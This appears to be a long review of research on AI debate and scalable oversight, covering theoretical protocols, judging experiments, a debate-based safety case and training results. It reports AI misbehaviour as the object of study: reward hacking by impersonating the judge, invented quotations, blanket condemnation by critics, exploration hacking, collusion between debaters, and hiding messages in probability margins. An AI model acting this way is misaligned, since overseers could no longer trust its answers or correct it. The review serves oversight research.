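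*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, examines the assumption that people are wrong about only a small fraction of questions. Even if people are right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%. The post suggests letting Bob overrule a small fraction of people's answers, so that Alice wins only if her argument holds up when those answers are changed. Alice has less room to steer in Chen and colleagues' protocol, because a fixed procedure determines the questions.

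A reader of the post asked how to measure the error rate when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise the tolerance until the AI can no longer do useful work, and then lower it slightly. This second method would show how much error developers can guard against while keeping the AI useful, which may be less than the error people make.

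For tasks that aren't robust, Chen and colleagues offer a different solution that needs only one question to the oracle, provided the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. Alice encodes all the task's questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the verifier uses the oracle to compare the two at a random point. As in the classical method, even one false answer shows up at almost every point. A database can be extended to answer such questions, but a person can't, so this doesn't help with human judgement.

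Both solutions require the verifier to know the procedure Alice is supposed to follow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks people don't know how to do, which are among the main reasons people want scalable oversight. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can work out how to break down each claim during the debate, as long as people can confirm that the breakdown is valid.

### Questioning a restored prover

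In *How to Avoid Debate*, Alice commits to her answers by sending a hash. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hash with rewinding, which is possible only because Alice is a program. The overseer saves her state once she has completed her list, asks for one answer, then restores the saved state and asks for another. Alice has no memory of the first question, so she can't adapt her second answer to it. Cross-examination in debate relies on copies of a debater for much the same reason.

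This version needs no cryptography and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After reading the procedure once, the verifier can check any number of results with work that depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on the robustness. But the guarantee fails if Alice can keep notes anywhere the overseer doesn't restore. An AI agent that can write files or use outside services would have to lose that access during questioning.

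Guan and colleagues tested the method with a digit classifier like the six-pixel judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The task was to determine whether most views in a large set, each showing six pixels of an image, pointed to a particular digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of questions to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

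On the largest tasks, the prover took about 60 times as long as doing the task directly, and the verifier saved time only above about seven million views. Each answer came from a stored table, so with a slow or expensive oracle the verifier would start saving time at far fewer views. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated such a majority from a similar number of random views without any prover. They had also selected images with fairly clear majorities. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and how long it takes, but it doesn't show how many realistic oversight tasks are robust.

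### Keeping the evidence secret

Sometimes the prover has good reason to withhold evidence. Suppose an AI has designed a drug whose structure is a trade secret, and a potential partner wants to know whether the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Anyone who receives a sample can work out the structure. A *zero-knowledge* proof would convince the partner that the molecule passes while revealing nothing else.

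*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this isn't always possible for tasks that consult an oracle, even if the verifier may work much longer than the task itself takes. Its example is a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where the prover claims that some molecule passes all the tests. If the verifier could be convinced without looking up any results in that molecule's row, a cheating prover could choose any molecule, pretend that it had passed, and send the same messages. So the verifier has to look up real results for the molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is.

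A second AI doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest debater knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that the impossibility result still applies.

The proposed solution is for the laboratory to digitally sign each result. The prover can then demonstrate that it holds signed results for a suitable molecule without revealing them. Signatures also allow quick verification in ordinary oversight, without requiring an opponent or a robust task. Everyone must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

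This works better for machines and laboratories than for human judgement. If a task involves 10,000 judgements, people have to make and sign all 10,000. In the other protocols, the AI can predict most of them, and people need to make only the few that the verifier checks.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The protocols discussed so far treat a failed check as proof that Alice lied. Zhang and colleagues analyse a setting where a person questions a single model and may carry out a check incorrectly. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The person rejects the claim after one failed check or if the rounds run out.

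The probability of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model says. This requires reliable limits, established for each kind of task, on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, across all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

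That product shrinks quickly. If both go well in 99% of rounds, the formula guarantees a true claim only a 55% chance of surviving 60 checks and a 15% chance of surviving 190. An overseer could tolerate a few failures, but would then need more checks to distinguish mistakes from lies. In the three-level debate with ρ = 4, a judge who makes random mistakes on 1% of the final questions would rule against an honest Alice in 1% of runs and against a dishonest Alice in as few as 2.5%. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take several hundred runs.

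Using more, smaller checks may be worthwhile if people carry them out more accurately. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort doesn't. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

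Their simulations used language models as both the prover and the reviewer. For some pairs of models, but not all, answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. The simulations had no human participants, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes.

### What an opponent adds

The table compares what each approach needs. All of them also depend on people giving good answers to the questions that reach them.

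| Approach | Second AI's job | What the task must be like | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Find a false step | Alice can write out every step | Bob can recognise the false step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate probabilities | Stable argument | Bob knows about as much as Alice |
| Sampling debate | Test sensitivity and draw subclaims | Stable argument | People can confirm each breakdown |
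| Single prover with a hash | None | Robust, known procedure | The cryptography is secure |
| Single prover with rewinding | None | Robust, known procedure | Alice keeps no outside memory |
| Signed answers | None | Known procedure | The signer is trustworthy and the cryptography is secure |

A second AI is most valuable when it knows which items to check. Suppose one of the ninety changed files contains the bug that charges customers twice. That one file makes the claim that all ninety are sound false, but a reviewer who checks ten at random has only an 11% chance of picking it. An opposing AI that has found the bug can name the file.

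If the argument is stable, a few hundred random checks can replace that knowledge, and the judge's software can choose them. Neither an opponent nor a few random checks will help if the argument is fragile and both AIs are unable to find the flaw.

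## Do opponents and critics help weaker judges in experiments?

An opposing AI can save a judge a lot of checking if it finds the flaw in an answer and the judge recognises it. To find out how often that happens, researchers choose questions with known answers, put the judge at a disadvantage, and count how often the judge answers correctly. The results depend heavily on the judge's disadvantage and on what the researchers compare debate with.

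### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

After the discouraging physics debates of 2020, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on questions about short science-fiction stories. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection that Guan and Hou later used, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine.

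After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. A logarithmic scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities, and a 0.05 deduction for each extra round discouraged judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest debater had often left out important evidence, or the judge had stopped too early.

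The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended one but only 74% when it defended a right answer. In the human experiments, the researchers added consultancy some months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time, which weakens the comparison between the two.

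In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

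Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This difference matters because training on a judge's verdicts rewards persuasiveness. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and they were right more often when they were more confident. Keeping only the verdicts that judges were at least 75% sure of left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

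### How the set-up can favour debate

When the story is hidden from the judge, debate can help by supplying relevant passages, and two debaters searching for evidence on opposite sides will supply more of them than one. Higher accuracy may therefore show that debate is good at delivering information, without showing that it helps anyone evaluate a difficult argument. Khan and colleagues found that when human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. They also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The person reviewing the payment software, by contrast, can see all of it but has difficulty understanding it.

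Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so it makes debate look better, sometimes much better. If an assistant is right about 85% of questions, a judge who believes everything it says is also right 85% of the time. If the assistant is instead assigned answers to defend, and half of them are wrong, the same judge is right only 50% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half the consultants are wrong, a judge who agrees that often can be right at most 60% of the time.

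Kenton and colleagues tested both problems in 2024 with nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every question set, but it did less well against a judge answering alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though letting the judge read the article helped more. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small gain and Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate than without it.

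Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the AI's choice, judges accepted somewhat fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones. Overall, judges were no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, because the AI was usually right and a judge who simply agreed with it did well. But such a judge is no use for training, because it approves right and wrong answers equally.

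### Debaters trained to win

Prompting a model to debate shows what it can do now, but training might teach it to argue better or to mislead the judge more effectively. Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to win debates about QuALITY stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on earlier verdicts, mainly to stop it agreeing with whoever was speaking. They trained the debater with a form of preference optimisation, which is simpler to run than standard reinforcement learning. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side at the end of the debate. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

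Training the debater made the judge's verdicts 4 percentage points more accurate and nearly doubled the amount the debater quoted from the story. A consultant trained in the same way became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. The consultant's persuasive techniques also worked less well on a different judge, while the debater did almost as well as it had with the original judge.

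Arnesen and colleagues also tested which parts of a debate help the judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Judging two consultants separately, one for each answer, and averaging the results raised this to 72%. Reading both consultants together raised it to 75%, and a full debate, in which the two sides replied to each other, raised it to 77%. Hearing both sides therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Judges were also as accurate after one-round debates, which have no replies, as after two-round debates. This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relies on one side refuting the other's lies.

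Human judges may find a lone AI harder to resist than they did in 2023. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were equally persuasive whether their claim was true or false. The models were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when models did the persuading than when people did.

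These results apply more to consultancy than to debate. In a 2026 study of debate, Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through it, while weaker AI models did not. If this holds more widely, experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues' experiment, published in May 2026, removes both advantages described above. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no AI has to defend an answer it would reject. The same model plays proposer and critic, making two speeches in each role. The judge, a weaker model, labels the answer correct or incorrect. The experiment compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

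The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests can check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires a model to work out a rule from pairs of example grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of answers deserving that label that receive it with the share of answers receiving it that deserve it. The judge who approves everything scores 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

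The table shows the results for the five pairs of models. Gains are in hundredths of macro-F1, which the paper calls percentage points. The fifth column gives the share of all answers that were wrong but that the judge approved. The last column is based on a sample of transcripts and gives the share of the judge's right verdicts that included some checking of its own.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Wrong answers approved, consultancy → debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
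|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

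Debate clearly helped the first three judges, but the gains for the last two are indistinguishable from zero. With simpler judge instructions, the first judge's gain falls to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the AI for bad work. In the Claude result, though, the judge still approved wrong answers slightly more often with a consultant and a critic (18.5% of cases) than when it saw only the answer (16.0%). The consultant's arguments alone had raised mistaken approvals to 27.7%, while almost eliminating mistaken rejections, which occurred in 21.0% of cases without arguments.

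The later speeches made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after a full debate. A second, independent consultant was not a good substitute for the critic. In the programming tasks, it didn't clearly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. If the aim is only to label an answer, one critique seems to be enough. Longer exchanges might be useful in training, which the experiment didn't include.

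### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better at this than the judge was when working from the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was better by less than one point.

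Knowing that a model checks answers better than it finds them isn't enough to predict success. All five debater models had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly.

One programming task shows how a critic can help. The program has to build a tree, a branching structure with one root, so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge checked only the examples in the problem statement and approved the program because they passed. In the debate, the critic explained that a tree with n points must have a total of at least 2n − 1. The judge then made up its own test, with three points and a requested total of 3, and rejected the program because it would build a tree with a total of 5.

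In another task, the gpt-oss judge ignored an equally good objection. The critic pointed out that the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The judge drew up a table stating that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program contained no such rule, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

A critic helps a strong judge less. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pair's debates to a judge of the same size as the critic, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler instructions, the lead was 1.9, which could be due to chance. The lead shrank because consultancy's score rose from 69 to as much as 82, while debate scored between 83 and 85 in every version.

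The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for its own counterexamples. This sometimes led it to invent bugs. In one debate, both AIs correctly said that a program worked, but the judge ruled that it would overwrite the end of a list, although the line just above prevented that. The simpler instructions weren't better for every judge, since they lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

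Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions. Both held in the three pairs where debate helped and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairs also contain the most capable models, and general ability might explain the pattern equally well. One AI reviewer, Claude Opus, produced the figures for how often judges checked, and no person confirmed its labels. A fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a quirk of the reviewer, but smaller differences in that column mean little. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis.

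### How far ahead can the debaters be?

A critic has to know more than the judge to be useful, but the judge may be unable to follow a critic that knows far more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how debate changes as this gap widens. They measured models' general ability by their Elo ratings on a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Elo ratings are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 1 point in every 11 games.

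The researchers ran debates with many combinations of models and fitted lines relating general ability to success as a debater or judge. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. The researchers used these lines to calculate the chance that oversight succeeds, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that each oversee a stronger one. The chance falls as the gap in general ability between the weakest overseer and the strongest model grows. At a gap of 400 points, it is 51.7% even with the best number of intermediate models, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

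That figure is an extrapolation that assumes the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. The debaters were also following prompts and had not been trained to win. Still, the estimate does not support the idea that debate lets a fixed judge oversee ever more capable AIs.

### Experts who try to agree

If weak judges can't follow a dispute between experts, the experts could try to settle it themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) base a protocol on human mediation. Two AI experts answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the *crux*, the premise or step that divides them, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

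The test used 620 multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts initially answered correctly. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions in over 100 subjects). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
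|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the experts' two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did much better on average, but most of its advantage came from the second pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges were more accurate when they read two separate arguments. On average, a judge who knew which expert was better could have done slightly better still by always believing that expert.

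The judge had little influence on these results. The experts agreed on about 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*, in which both experts settle on a wrong answer. On HLE, Claude started with the right answer to 63.6% of the questions, but it often gave up a correct answer in its discussions with GPT-4o, and the judges were right on only 38%.

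Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason in good faith. They write that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate and for their own protocol, disagreement resolution, but theirs may be more vulnerable. If a dishonest expert convinces the other one, nobody is left to object and the judge accepts the result, whereas an opponent in a debate can't concede. Debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger, which suggests that an able judge can learn something from a continuing dispute. This kind of mediation looks most useful for honest experts who make different mistakes, but scalable oversight also has to deal with dishonest AIs.

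### What checkable tasks can show

All these experiments need an answer key, and the key can be wrong. In earlier work with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to make judges much worse. They approved 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Its test accepted only nine, so a judge who approved a program that followed the instructions was counted as mistaken. A review done largely by AI found flaws in 57% of the tasks. The team rewrote many of them and used other problems for the main experiment.

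An answer key also can't show whether a judge approved an answer for good reasons. In a trial debate about a mathematical inequality, the proposer reached the right number by assuming, without proof, that one particular sequence was the best possible. The critic missed this gap, but the debate still counts as a success when scored against the answer key. When the question is whether a module will be easy to maintain, there is no final number to check, so the judge can assess only the reasons.

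Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is better than the judge on the intended kind of task before relying on it. Researchers can't measure this directly when nobody knows the right answers. *Sandwiching*, the design that Michael and colleagues adapted, is a partial substitute in which a less informed judge faces questions that better-informed people can settle. For the payment software, experienced engineers could spend a week on each of fifty modules, and researchers could then check whether a reviewer with an afternoon and an AI critic reaches the same conclusions. This would work only as long as the engineers' judgement was better than the AI's.

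Failures on checkable tasks are more informative than successes. The gpt-oss judge had the whole program and a specific input to try but still approved the wrong answer, so there is little reason to trust it with a vaguer objection. A success shows that a judge can use criticism it can check. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can also give judges something to check in open-ended work by exposing hidden assumptions and small factual claims, but they haven't tested this. A critic could replace the vague objection "This module will be hard to maintain" with "Adding a currency means editing eleven files", which a reviewer can check, although someone must still decide whether eleven is too many.

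## Would training in these roles produce an honest system?

A critic that helps a judge recognise wrong answers makes the training reward more accurate, but an accurate reward doesn't guarantee an honest model. The theorems about debate describe which strategy wins, but training may never find it. A model that does find it may follow it only when it predicts that someone will judge its work.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to close these gaps. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developers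 reset the datacentre. "Honest" here means only that the agent's answers are correct. The argument needs five things to be true:

1. Debate rewards correct answers.
2. Training comes close to the equilibrium in which both debaters play their best strategies.
3. The debaters haven't avoided trying strategies that would have earned them more.
4. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising once the agent is in use.
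5. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, count the third as part of the second. They don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, and they leave blank some of the places reserved for evidence.

### Does debate reward correct answers?

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every end point. Nobody could run it, so debate has to reach the same conclusions by following a single line of argument. A developer must show both that debate does this and that the procedure's conclusions are true.

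For the first part, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, which has a proof for stable arguments, but they have no evidence yet that arguments about AI research are stable. For the second part, one danger is that a debater uses the same word differently in different subclaims. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this. Another danger is that judges repeatedly make the same kinds of mistake. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure.

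*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how much debaters can sway human judges by exploiting their biases. Language models debated who was guilty in short detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a bias, for example with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

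The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure doesn't show the average effect of jargon or length. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge. The rewriting was meant to help either side, so training could reward both honest and dishonest debaters for a manipulative style.

One proposed remedy is a jury of several judges. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar technologies, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. A weighted vote among judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left about a third of verdicts wrong. When similar judges discussed a question, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, but the reverse was true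 in diverse groups.

Juries did not significantly help the AI judges in the same study. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. This is a serious limitation because training requires far more verdicts than people could supply.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly proposes letting Bob overrule a few human answers. Both proposals depend on the debaters knowing where people go wrong and not abusing these powers.

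### Correct answers with a hidden aim

A debater can influence a judge without causing a wrong verdict. Suppose the payment software contains several bugs from each of two teams, and Alice has to name one. She can suggest that one team is careless by always choosing that team's bugs, even though every bug she names is real. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

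In the version of doubly-efficient debate for tasks with random steps, Alice states the probability of each outcome before the debaters draw one. If Bob disputes a probability, Alice loses when it is too far from the verifier's own estimate.

The verifier has to allow some margin because everyone is estimating from samples. For a task with K = 1, where K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors, the margin is 1/600. Alice can use part of this margin to send a message. She raises all her probabilities by Δ if the answer to some hidden question is yes, and lowers them if it is no. Her chance of winning barely changes as long as Δ is below 1/2,400.

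The information she discloses over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals the hidden answer. With the largest safe Δ, this disclosure takes some multiple of 5.8 million steps, which is far longer than any conversation, but the protocol is intended for very long computations.

Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob object to drift, meaning that Alice's errors over the last W steps lean in one direction on average. With W = 10,000, an Alice who shifts every probability by 1/15,000 or more wins at most one time in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The verifier has to do more work to check the whole window. Alice would also still pass if she alternated between raising and lowering her probabilities in a pattern the reader knew, because her errors would average out.

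These theorems measure information, not harm, and a true hint about maintenance might be harmless. The result matters more for the safety case, which requires that separate runs of the agent not coordinate, because a paper with no false statements could still carry a message from one run to another.

### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner and colleagues object that most theory assumes debaters who already know what the judge will accept. Even if a judge can certify a right answer once someone has argued for it well, a model may not be able to learn to find that answer from the judge's verdicts. The paper treats training as a series of questions. For each one, the proposer gives an answer, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the debaters the right answer.

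In a simple example, every debate is about the same yes-or-no question, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. One is conclusive, so a judge who hears it rules correctly. With the other, the verdict depends on the opponent's reply. Neither debater knows which argument is conclusive. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while they win, and changes them after a loss.

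If the opponent always agrees with the proposer, a proposer who starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, which happens a quarter of the time, wins every round and never learns. If the opponent always disagrees, the proposer keeps losing until it finds the right answer and the conclusive argument, after 1.5 losses on average.

The usual worst-case measure of performance doesn't rule out an opponent who always agrees. Against a perfect proposer, every opponent loses every round, so all opponents score the same. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure *regret*, which counts only the losses that an opponent could have avoided. Practical training rewards an opponent for each win against the proposer it actually faces, which makes it less likely to end up always agreeing.

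In another constructed example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still answer half the questions wrongly, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, which can't be assumed in scalable oversight.

They also show that learning from debate can be very sensitive to wrong verdicts. In one example, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. If about 100 verdicts in 300 rounds are wrong, they can do no better than 150 mistakes. More generally, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts times the number of mistakes made under a perfect judge. A learner who sees labelled answers makes only about one extra mistake per wrong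 label in the long run. These are worst cases, but they count against Buhl and colleagues' assumption that random judging errors will cancel out during training.

### What happens in actual training

Google DeepMind's experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the most direct evidence on whether training works. One Gemini model learned to play both Alice, who solved competition-style maths problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

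When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. By the end, nearly all her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and Alice's peak without Bob. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, nobody would know to stop training at the peak.

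The researchers also tested whether training had settled by matching versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. They did this because the win rate could hold steady even if both players were improving at the same pace. After about 40% of the training, neither player was clearly improving, and they weren't cycling through strategies. This is evidence that the outcome was stable, but not that it was the best possible. Bob could learn to classify solutions accurately when trained on the right answers, so the debate hadn't brought out everything Bob was able to do.

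Bob did not become honest either. The researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating Alice overrode the instruction. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote long critiques that won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

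*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes the same problem in a smaller experiment. The critic learned to condemn every solution, sometimes after saying that it looked correct. The weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. The researchers suggest penalising critics for baseless objections, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time so that the critic doesn't get the last word.

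The DeepMind team doesn't mind if Bob lies, according to its blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, because only Alice's first answer would reach users and Bob's job is to test it as hard as possible. This is reasonable as long as the judge can detect his lies. However, the training aims to make the model honest only in Alice's role, even though the same network plays both.

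Both DeepMind documents describe a research experiment, not the training of a released model. The team expects companies to use current AI systems to supply rewards for training the next generation, with debate making those rewards more accurate. People would design the rules and audit the results. This forecast does not show whether any company already trains its products this way.

### Holding back, colluding and missing the same flaw

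A model could also distort its own training by *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding behaviour that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, Bob might hide a strong objection from people by never trying it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee against this and call the lack of one "a major gap". One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking, provided that Bob is really trying. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) demonstrates the behaviour only in models that researchers deliberately trained to do it, so we don't know how often it would arise naturally.

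Two debaters could also collude. Neither gains by letting the other win a single debate, but they might both gain from colluding if they cared about something beyond that debate, which is why Hubinger wanted myopic AIs. The DeepMind team acknowledges that already misaligned AIs could easily work together to fool the judge. It proposes starting debate training before the models are that misaligned, while each still gains by exposing the other. Debate would then help prevent collusion from developing, but it wouldn't be a reliable way to test a model that people already distrust.

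Training would probably use a model that imitates human judges, and this model might also scheme, misrepresenting their judgments to help the agent. Buhl and colleagues propose using a model that tests show is too weak to scheme. This seems more achievable than proving that a powerful debater is honest, because the judge model doesn't need to be superhuman.

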